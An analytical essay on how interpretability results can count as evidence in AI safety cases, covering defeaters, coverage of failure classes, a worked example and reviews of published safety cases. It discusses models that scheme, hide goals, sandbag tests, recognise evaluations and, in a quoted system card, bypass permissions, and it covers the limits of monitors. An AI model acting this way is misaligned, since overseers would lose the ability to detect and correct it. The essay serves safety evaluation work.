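A tool's detection rate determines how much a clean result should reassure an auditor about one class of fault. But someone deciding whether to release a model has to consider every class, including those the tool misses. Developers can set out this reasoning in a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) explain in *Safety cases for frontier AI* that the nuclear and aviation industries already use them. The developer usually writes one before a major decision, and a reviewer checks it before the decision-makers see it.

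Buhl and colleagues assume that a system is unsafe until a convincing argument shows otherwise, which puts the burden of proof on the developer. A clean result from the tool is therefore not evidence of safety unless the developer can explain why the tool would have revealed a fault if there had been one.

### Claims, arguments, evidence and defeaters

A common notation divides a safety case into claims about the system, evidence such as test results, and arguments that link the evidence to the claims. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) uses this notation to sketch how a developer could argue that a model poses no unacceptable risk of cyberattacks.

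The template relies mainly on two kinds of argument. Decomposition splits a broad claim into narrower ones, such as one for each type of attack. This works only if the narrower claims together cover the broad one. Substitution replaces a claim that is hard to test with a similar one that is easier to test. For example, "the model is bad at finding software vulnerabilities" becomes "the model fails this set of vulnerability tests". This requires a further claim that the tests represent real conditions.

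A safety case that uses interpretability evidence needs both decomposition and substitution. It decomposes a claim by failure class, so the list of classes has to be complete. It also makes a substitution when it treats a clean result as a sign that the model is sound, so the tool has to be good at revealing the fault in question.

A defeater is a stated reason why part of the case may fail. Barrett and colleagues distinguish three types:

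- A **rebutting** defeater is evidence that a claim is false.
- An **undermining** defeater is a reason to doubt the evidence itself.
- An **undercutting** defeater accepts the evidence but denies that it supports the claim.

For example, Google DeepMind published a safety case in 2025 about scheming, in which a model secretly pursues aims its developer didn't intend. DeepMind argued that a scheming model could cause severe harm only if it understood its own situation and was as stealthy as the most skilled humans, and that Gemini 2.5 Pro didn't have both abilities. Six outside reviewers spent about four person-months examining the argument, and *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) sets out their objections.

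One premise was that people under ordinary oversight can't cause severe harm. The reviewers rebutted it with two accidents that involved no stealth. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In 2012, faulty code at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost over $460 million. The reviewers also undermined the evidence for this premise by pointing out that what DeepMind had labelled "threat modelling and examples" was only a short paragraph containing neither. They undercut the claim about situational awareness by showing that the papers DeepMind cited supported a weaker claim.

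### A worked example

Suppose a developer wants to release a coding assistant and claims that it has no concealed harmful goal. The developer splits this claim into parts, one for each class of failure, and tests an interpretability tool on planted faults from two of the classes. The developer counts a clean result as evidence for a class only if the tool finds at least 75% of the planted faults in that class and raises false alarms on at most 10% of sound models (both figures are invented).

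| Type of concealed goal | Measured coverage | Evidence in the safety case |
|---|---|---|
| Active in most conversations | 27 of 30 faults found, 2 false alarms on 40 sound models | A clean result from the tool, and a review of transcripts |
| Active only in certain contexts | 11 of 30 faults found, 2 false alarms on 40 sound models | Human approval for risky actions, and monitoring |
| Underperforming on purpose in tests | Not measured | Training on correct solutions before testing the assistant's abilities |
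| Anything else | Can't be measured | Human approval, monitoring, and a plan for withdrawing the assistant |

The tool's clean result appears only in the first row. If the prior probability of a goal of that type is 10%, the clean result lowers it to about 1.2%.

Human approval and monitoring, the evidence in the other three rows, can limit the damage from a concealed goal but can't show that the assistant doesn't have one. The developer therefore can't support the original claim for those three classes. If the evidence is good enough, the table could instead support the claim that releasing the assistant for this use poses no unacceptable risk from a concealed harmful goal. The evidence in the first row would make such a goal unlikely, and the evidence in the other rows would limit the damage it could do.

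Each type of defeater would affect the first row differently. A log showing the assistant hiding a security hole in a customer's code and then lying about it would rebut the claim that the assistant has no such goal. The developer couldn't answer this by citing the tool's detection rate, because the clean result would be one of the tool's misses.

An undermining defeater would cast doubt on the figure of 27 out of 30. For example, the graders might have accepted the auditors' vague guesses as correct, or the developer might have measured the rate on an older version of the assistant. Repeating the measurement properly would resolve either doubt.

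An undercutting defeater is harder to resolve. The tool may really have found 27 of 30 planted goals, but if narrow training made them unusually easy to detect, the result is weak evidence that the tool would find a goal that developed by accident. The developer can't repeat the test on natural goals because it doesn't have 30 of them, but it can lower its estimate of the detection rate. If it assumes 50%, the chance that the model has such a goal despite a clean result would be about 5.5%, and the developer would have to ask whether the rest of the evidence is strong enough to compensate for the higher risk.

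### What developers do now

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) similarly divides misalignment (a model acting on aims its developer didn't intend) into cases the company knows about and cases it may have missed. It then divides the unknown cases into pervasive and context-dependent forms. Anthropic claims that severe pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely". For severe context-dependent misalignment, it claims only that the expected harm is low, which, as in the worked example, is weaker than claiming that the failure is absent.

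Four arguments support the claim about pervasive misalignment, drawing on experience with earlier models, experiments with training processes designed to be adversarial, the training of the models in question, and an alignment assessment of those models. Anthropic judges that two of these arguments make pervasive misalignment "unlikely" and the other two only "somewhat unlikely". Combining them into "very unlikely" is reasonable if they are largely independent, but less so if the same mistake, such as a wrong assumption about what misalignment looks like, could affect several of them. Anthropic also lists ways the whole argument could fail, including that models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

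Interpretability tools mostly contribute to alignment assessments. According to the research digest *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of May and June*, natural-language autoencoders used in the audit of Claude Opus 4.6 revealed that the model suspected it was being tested but didn't say so. This positive finding doesn't depend on the tool having a high detection rate. It is also an undercutting defeater, because good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence of good behaviour elsewhere if the model suspects it is being tested.

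Anthropic has also built monitors on tools that put a model's internal activity into words, and uses them on its deployed models. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, wrote in December that these monitors aren't yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. A developer could still cite such a monitor as an additional chance to catch a problem. But if the safety case fails without the monitor, it is relying on the monitor as a primary defence.

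Outside review has been limited. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, assessed the misalignment section of the August report. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe their review as relatively lightweight and based only on the report. Anthropic had the right to veto publication but made no redactions. Reviewers who see only a report can find gaps in its argument, but they can't check whether a tool works. This may change, since Anthropic announced in October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that a METR team now has access similar to an employee's.

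Companies that build products on someone else's model have even less to go on. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) consider a fictional robot maker that wants to use an AI coding agent. The company would benefit from a safety case for the underlying model, which it could build into its own, but developers of frontier models don't currently provide these to customers. Without one, the robot maker can't fill in the coverage column of a table like the one above.

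### Three views of interpretability as safety evidence

#### A necessary independent check

In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Dario Amodei, a co-founder of Anthropic, made the best-known argument for relying on interpretability. He argues that if a model is trying to deceive people, its behaviour is the least trustworthy evidence about it, and he compares questioning such a model to asking someone whether they are a terrorist. He wants interpretability to work like a test set, the data that developers keep out of training to measure the result fairly. Training may teach a model to look aligned, but a tool that had no part in the training can provide a separate check.

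The argument has grown stronger since then. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so people who read its transcripts see less of that reasoning. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) adds that black-box tests can expose a failure without explaining it. If a model gives bomb-making instructions when threatened with deletion, the test shows that the safeguard failed but not why, or how to fix it.

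In AuditBench, black-box questioning did better than white-box tools, but this and similar results may also not apply to commercial models. A commenter on a post by Neel Nanda, discussed below, pointed out that companies put far more effort into training a friendly persona than researchers put into their model organisms. A commercial model's words may therefore be less reliable evidence about its internals than a model organism's.

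These are good reasons to want an independent check, but they don't show that current tools provide one. A tool can be completely independent of training and still miss most faults. Amodei described a reliable "brain scan" as a long-term aim and said his company's goal was to reliably detect most model problems by 2027. He also thought it was too early for governments to mandate such scans, because it wasn't clear what a law should require of companies.

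#### One imperfect layer among several

Neel Nanda, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, used to agree that interpretability was a path to highly reliable safeguards. In *Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI* (2025), he argued that people were holding black-box methods to a standard that interpretability doesn't meet either. Current interpretability tools make errors too, and proving that a model contains no deceptive mechanism seems extremely hard, because an auditor could always have missed one. He still expects interpretability to add a signal that is less correlated with the others, and to make deception riskier for a model even when detection isn't guaranteed.

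One reader replied that understanding 99.9% of a model might be enough, because developers could run only that part and leave out anything hidden in the rest. Another answered that existing explanations accounted for perhaps 20–50% of the tiny parts of models they were meant to explain. Nanda doubted that current measures of understanding would rule out something hidden in the part that seemed to be explained.

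His argument for a portfolio depends on the layers missing different faults. A developer who wants credit for an interpretability layer therefore still has to measure how much its misses overlap with those of the other methods.

#### Inadmissible for claims of absence until validated

On the strictest view, a safety case shouldn't include a clean result from an interpretability tool until someone has measured what the tool misses. This view follows from the burden of proof that Buhl and colleagues describe, since an unknown detection rate could be zero. *Whatever the Odds* (Henry, 2026) quotes Nanda as optimistic about using interpretability to demonstrate misalignment, "but failure to do so tells us little."

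An auditor who finds a suspicious feature can investigate it by other means, but a clean result leaves nothing to investigate. Accepting clean results too easily could also create false assurance, which Buhl and colleagues note is a risk that critics see in other industries' safety cases. A heading such as "interpretability audit: no problems found" could easily have that effect. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) recommends research into using interpretability for safety cases but describes current explainability tools as often unreliable. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) says that the efficacy and limits of many monitoring techniques are poorly understood.

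This view becomes unreasonable if "validated" means tested on concealed goals that arose naturally, because there are too few known examples for anyone to meet that standard. It is also unfair if it applies only to interpretability, because a behavioural test that finds nothing also has an unknown detection rate unless someone has measured it. Nanda makes a similar complaint about uneven standards, but in the opposite direction.

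The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because Amodei argues for why a check on internals is worth having, Nanda discusses how far to trust it, and the strict view concerns one particular use of it. A developer can accept all three by using the tools freely to look for faults, but counting a clean result as evidence that a failure is absent only for classes of failure where the tool's coverage is known. The same condition should apply to black-box evidence that a failure is absent.

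### Rules for admitting the evidence

#### Measure coverage by class, on the audited model

A safety case should state the tool's detection and false alarm rates for each failure class, who used the tool, how researchers planted the faults and how strong those faults were. A single confidence figure for the whole case would leave out this information, and few practitioners would trust it. Barrett and colleagues cite a study in which 13 of 19 safety practitioners viewed putting numbers on confidence in a safety case negatively, and only one viewed it positively. Rates for individual classes are easier to check because they come from experiments that others can repeat.

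Rates measured on another model may not hold for the one under audit, so it is best to plant test faults in copies of that model. An outside team could plant one secret fault in each of 20 copies, train another 20 on harmless data, and give all 40 to the auditors in random order. The auditors would examine every copy the same way as the original, without knowing how many had a planted fault.

Without the harmless training, 20 untouched copies would amount to one test because they would be identical, and auditors could identify the faulty copies just by detecting retraining. An alarm on a harmlessly trained copy may still be correct, because every copy inherits any natural fault in the original. If auditors report the same problem in most of the copies, they should look for it in the original before counting it as a false alarm.

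The blind game that Treutlein and colleagues ran with five versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 shows that a developer can do this with a commercial model, although their saboteurs did not try to hide. The main obstacles are cost, because each copy of a large model needs its own training and audit, and access, because only the developer or a closely embedded evaluator can train one. The test also can't resolve the undercutting defeater in the worked example, since the faults are still planted. It measures how well these auditors would find planted faults in this model, which is more relevant than a rate from a public benchmark.

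#### Compare with the transcripts

A tool may provide nothing that the auditor didn't already have. Barrett and colleagues give a formula for how much a second piece of evidence, E₂, adds to a first, E₁, in support of a claim C:

P(C | E₁, E₂) / P(C | E₁) = P(E₂ | C, E₁) / P(E₂ | E₁)

A second piece of evidence adds the most support for a claim when it is likely if the claim is true but unlikely given the first piece alone. Suppose auditors have read a model's transcripts, found nothing wrong, and are 95% confident that it has no concealed goal. They then run a tool that gives a clean result for 95% of models without concealed goals. If it also gives a clean result for 95% of models that have concealed goals but whose transcripts look fine, a clean result doesn't change the auditors' confidence. If it does so for only 30% of those models, a clean result multiplies their confidence by 0.95/0.9175,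 or about 1.035, raising it to 98.4%.

The relevant detection rate is the rate on faults that transcript readers miss. A tool could find 70% of all planted faults and still add nothing to a clean transcript review, if readers would have found the same 70%. The blind test can measure this rate if one team reads only the transcripts and the developer then calculates the tool's detection rate on the copies that this team wrongly passed. Zhong and colleagues recommend giving the black-box comparison the same budget as the white-box tool, because otherwise the tool could appear to provide extra insight when the difference came from extra effort.

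#### Check causal claims by intervening

Developers also use interpretability to explain known misconduct. Karvonen and colleagues quote a typical finding from a recent system card: "the model viewed its permissions bypass as a legitimate strategy". This describes what the model represented, but it reassures readers only because it implies that the model wouldn't have bypassed its permissions if it had thought this was wrong. In the CHIVE experiments, tools that read activations didn't help predict such effects.

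A safety case that relies on an implied cause should include an experiment that changes that cause. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Google DeepMind's interpretability team, 2025) gives an example. When Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misalignment unexpectedly fell to 0%. The model could have been better behaved, or it could have recognised the tests. Anthropic used steering to suppress the model's awareness of being tested, which helps to separate the two explanations. If misaligned behaviour returns under steering, the 0% probably understated the model's misalignment.

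The experiment has its own defeaters. If the model continues to behave well, the steering may have failed to suppress the awareness. If it behaves badly, the steering may have caused the misconduct, just as honesty steering led AuditBench models to confess to things they hadn't done. Steering with the same strength in a random direction would be a useful comparison. Karvonen and colleagues accept that it is often hard to design an experiment that changes only the suspected cause. If nobody can design one, the finding can stay in the safety case as a suggestion, but no claim should depend on it.

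#### Measure again when the model changes

Coverage is specific to a tool, a user and a version of a model. DeepMind's reviewers criticised its safety case for not explaining what would make the case invalid. This was a serious omission because developers deliberately improve some of the abilities the case says the model lacks, such as situational awareness, to make their products more useful. Buhl and colleagues sketch a case that allows for a stated amount of further improvement. Once the model exceeds that amount, the developer has to write a new case.

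Repeating the full set of blind tests after every update would be impractical, but a small sample can reveal a large drop in coverage. If a tool used to find 90% of planted faults and now finds six out of ten, its coverage has almost certainly fallen. At the old rate, a result that bad would occur only about 1% of the time. A good result is less conclusive, because a tool whose detection rate had dropped to 70% would still find at least nine out of ten about 15% of the time. A quick check is therefore suitable for minor updates, while a new base model or training method requires the full measurement. Optimising a model against a tool can also make the tool's measured coverage invalid.

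The developer needs to keep track of these defeaters. *Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) proposes a standard record for each one, based on a review of 46 papers. The record includes the system version, the conditions in which the defeater applies, the events that should prompt another look, and the remaining risk. For an interpretability tool, a card could record that coverage is unknown for models trained with a new method, and list the next such model as the trigger for new tests. So far, Gohar and colleagues have tried the cards in only two case studies.

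#### Use other evidence for uncovered classes

The cyber template is a useful model for the last row of the worked example. Goemans and colleagues separate familiar types of attack, which developers can test for, from new types that nobody has thought of. For the new types, they ask for evidence that the developer will notice an attack, revise the safety case, and act quickly enough to prevent serious harm. Developers can take the same approach to concealed goals for which no tool has known coverage.

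Monitoring works only if there is time to react. A developer can't withdraw a model after publishing its weights, and some harms can't be undone. A model with a concealed goal could also interfere with the monitoring. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues found in their robot-maker exercise that attacks on the systems used to check safety can lead to harm. If monitoring can't support the claim, the developer has to restrict what the model is allowed to do or not release it.

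### Two objections

Nobody will ever have a complete list of failure classes, which is a good reason to reject the claim that a model has no concealed harmful goal of any kind. The weaker claim that the risk is acceptable doesn't require a complete list, because the final row of the safety case covers whatever the other rows leave out. This row makes the decomposition complete but provides no evidence, so the developer still has to show that the model's permissions, the monitoring and the withdrawal plan would contain a fault that nobody has imagined.

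Past audits can give a rough idea of how large that final row is. If most faults found after an audit belong to classes already on the list, the list is probably useful. If they often fall outside it, as the invented user replies in AuditBench's models did, the developer should rely less on coverage and more on containment. Past audits can't show how many faults remain undiscovered. For a system that could cause an irreversible catastrophe, an incomplete list may be reason enough not to accept the case.

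Another objection is that strict rules would exclude useful hints. Natural-language autoencoders helped researchers find the mistranslated training data behind Claude's Russian answers, although nobody had measured how often the tool detects that type of fault. If safety cases excluded every tool without known coverage, auditors might stop using tools that help with such discoveries.

The rules restrict only what a developer can conclude from finding nothing, so a suspicious result from an untested tool can still enter the safety case as a possible defeater, which the developer then has to investigate. This could create a lot of work, since auditors in the sandbagging game suspected all three benign models. Barrett and colleagues suggest ranking defeaters by how much they would damage the case, how likely they are to be right, and how much effort it would take to resolve them. A developer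 can put off investigating a vague hint about a minor claim, but should delay the release if there is a plausible sign that the model is concealing a goal.

Treating the two kinds of result differently creates a bad incentive. If an untested tool can only weaken a developer's safety case, the developer is better off not running it. To avoid this, developers could agree before the audit with an outside evaluator on which tools to run, and report every result.
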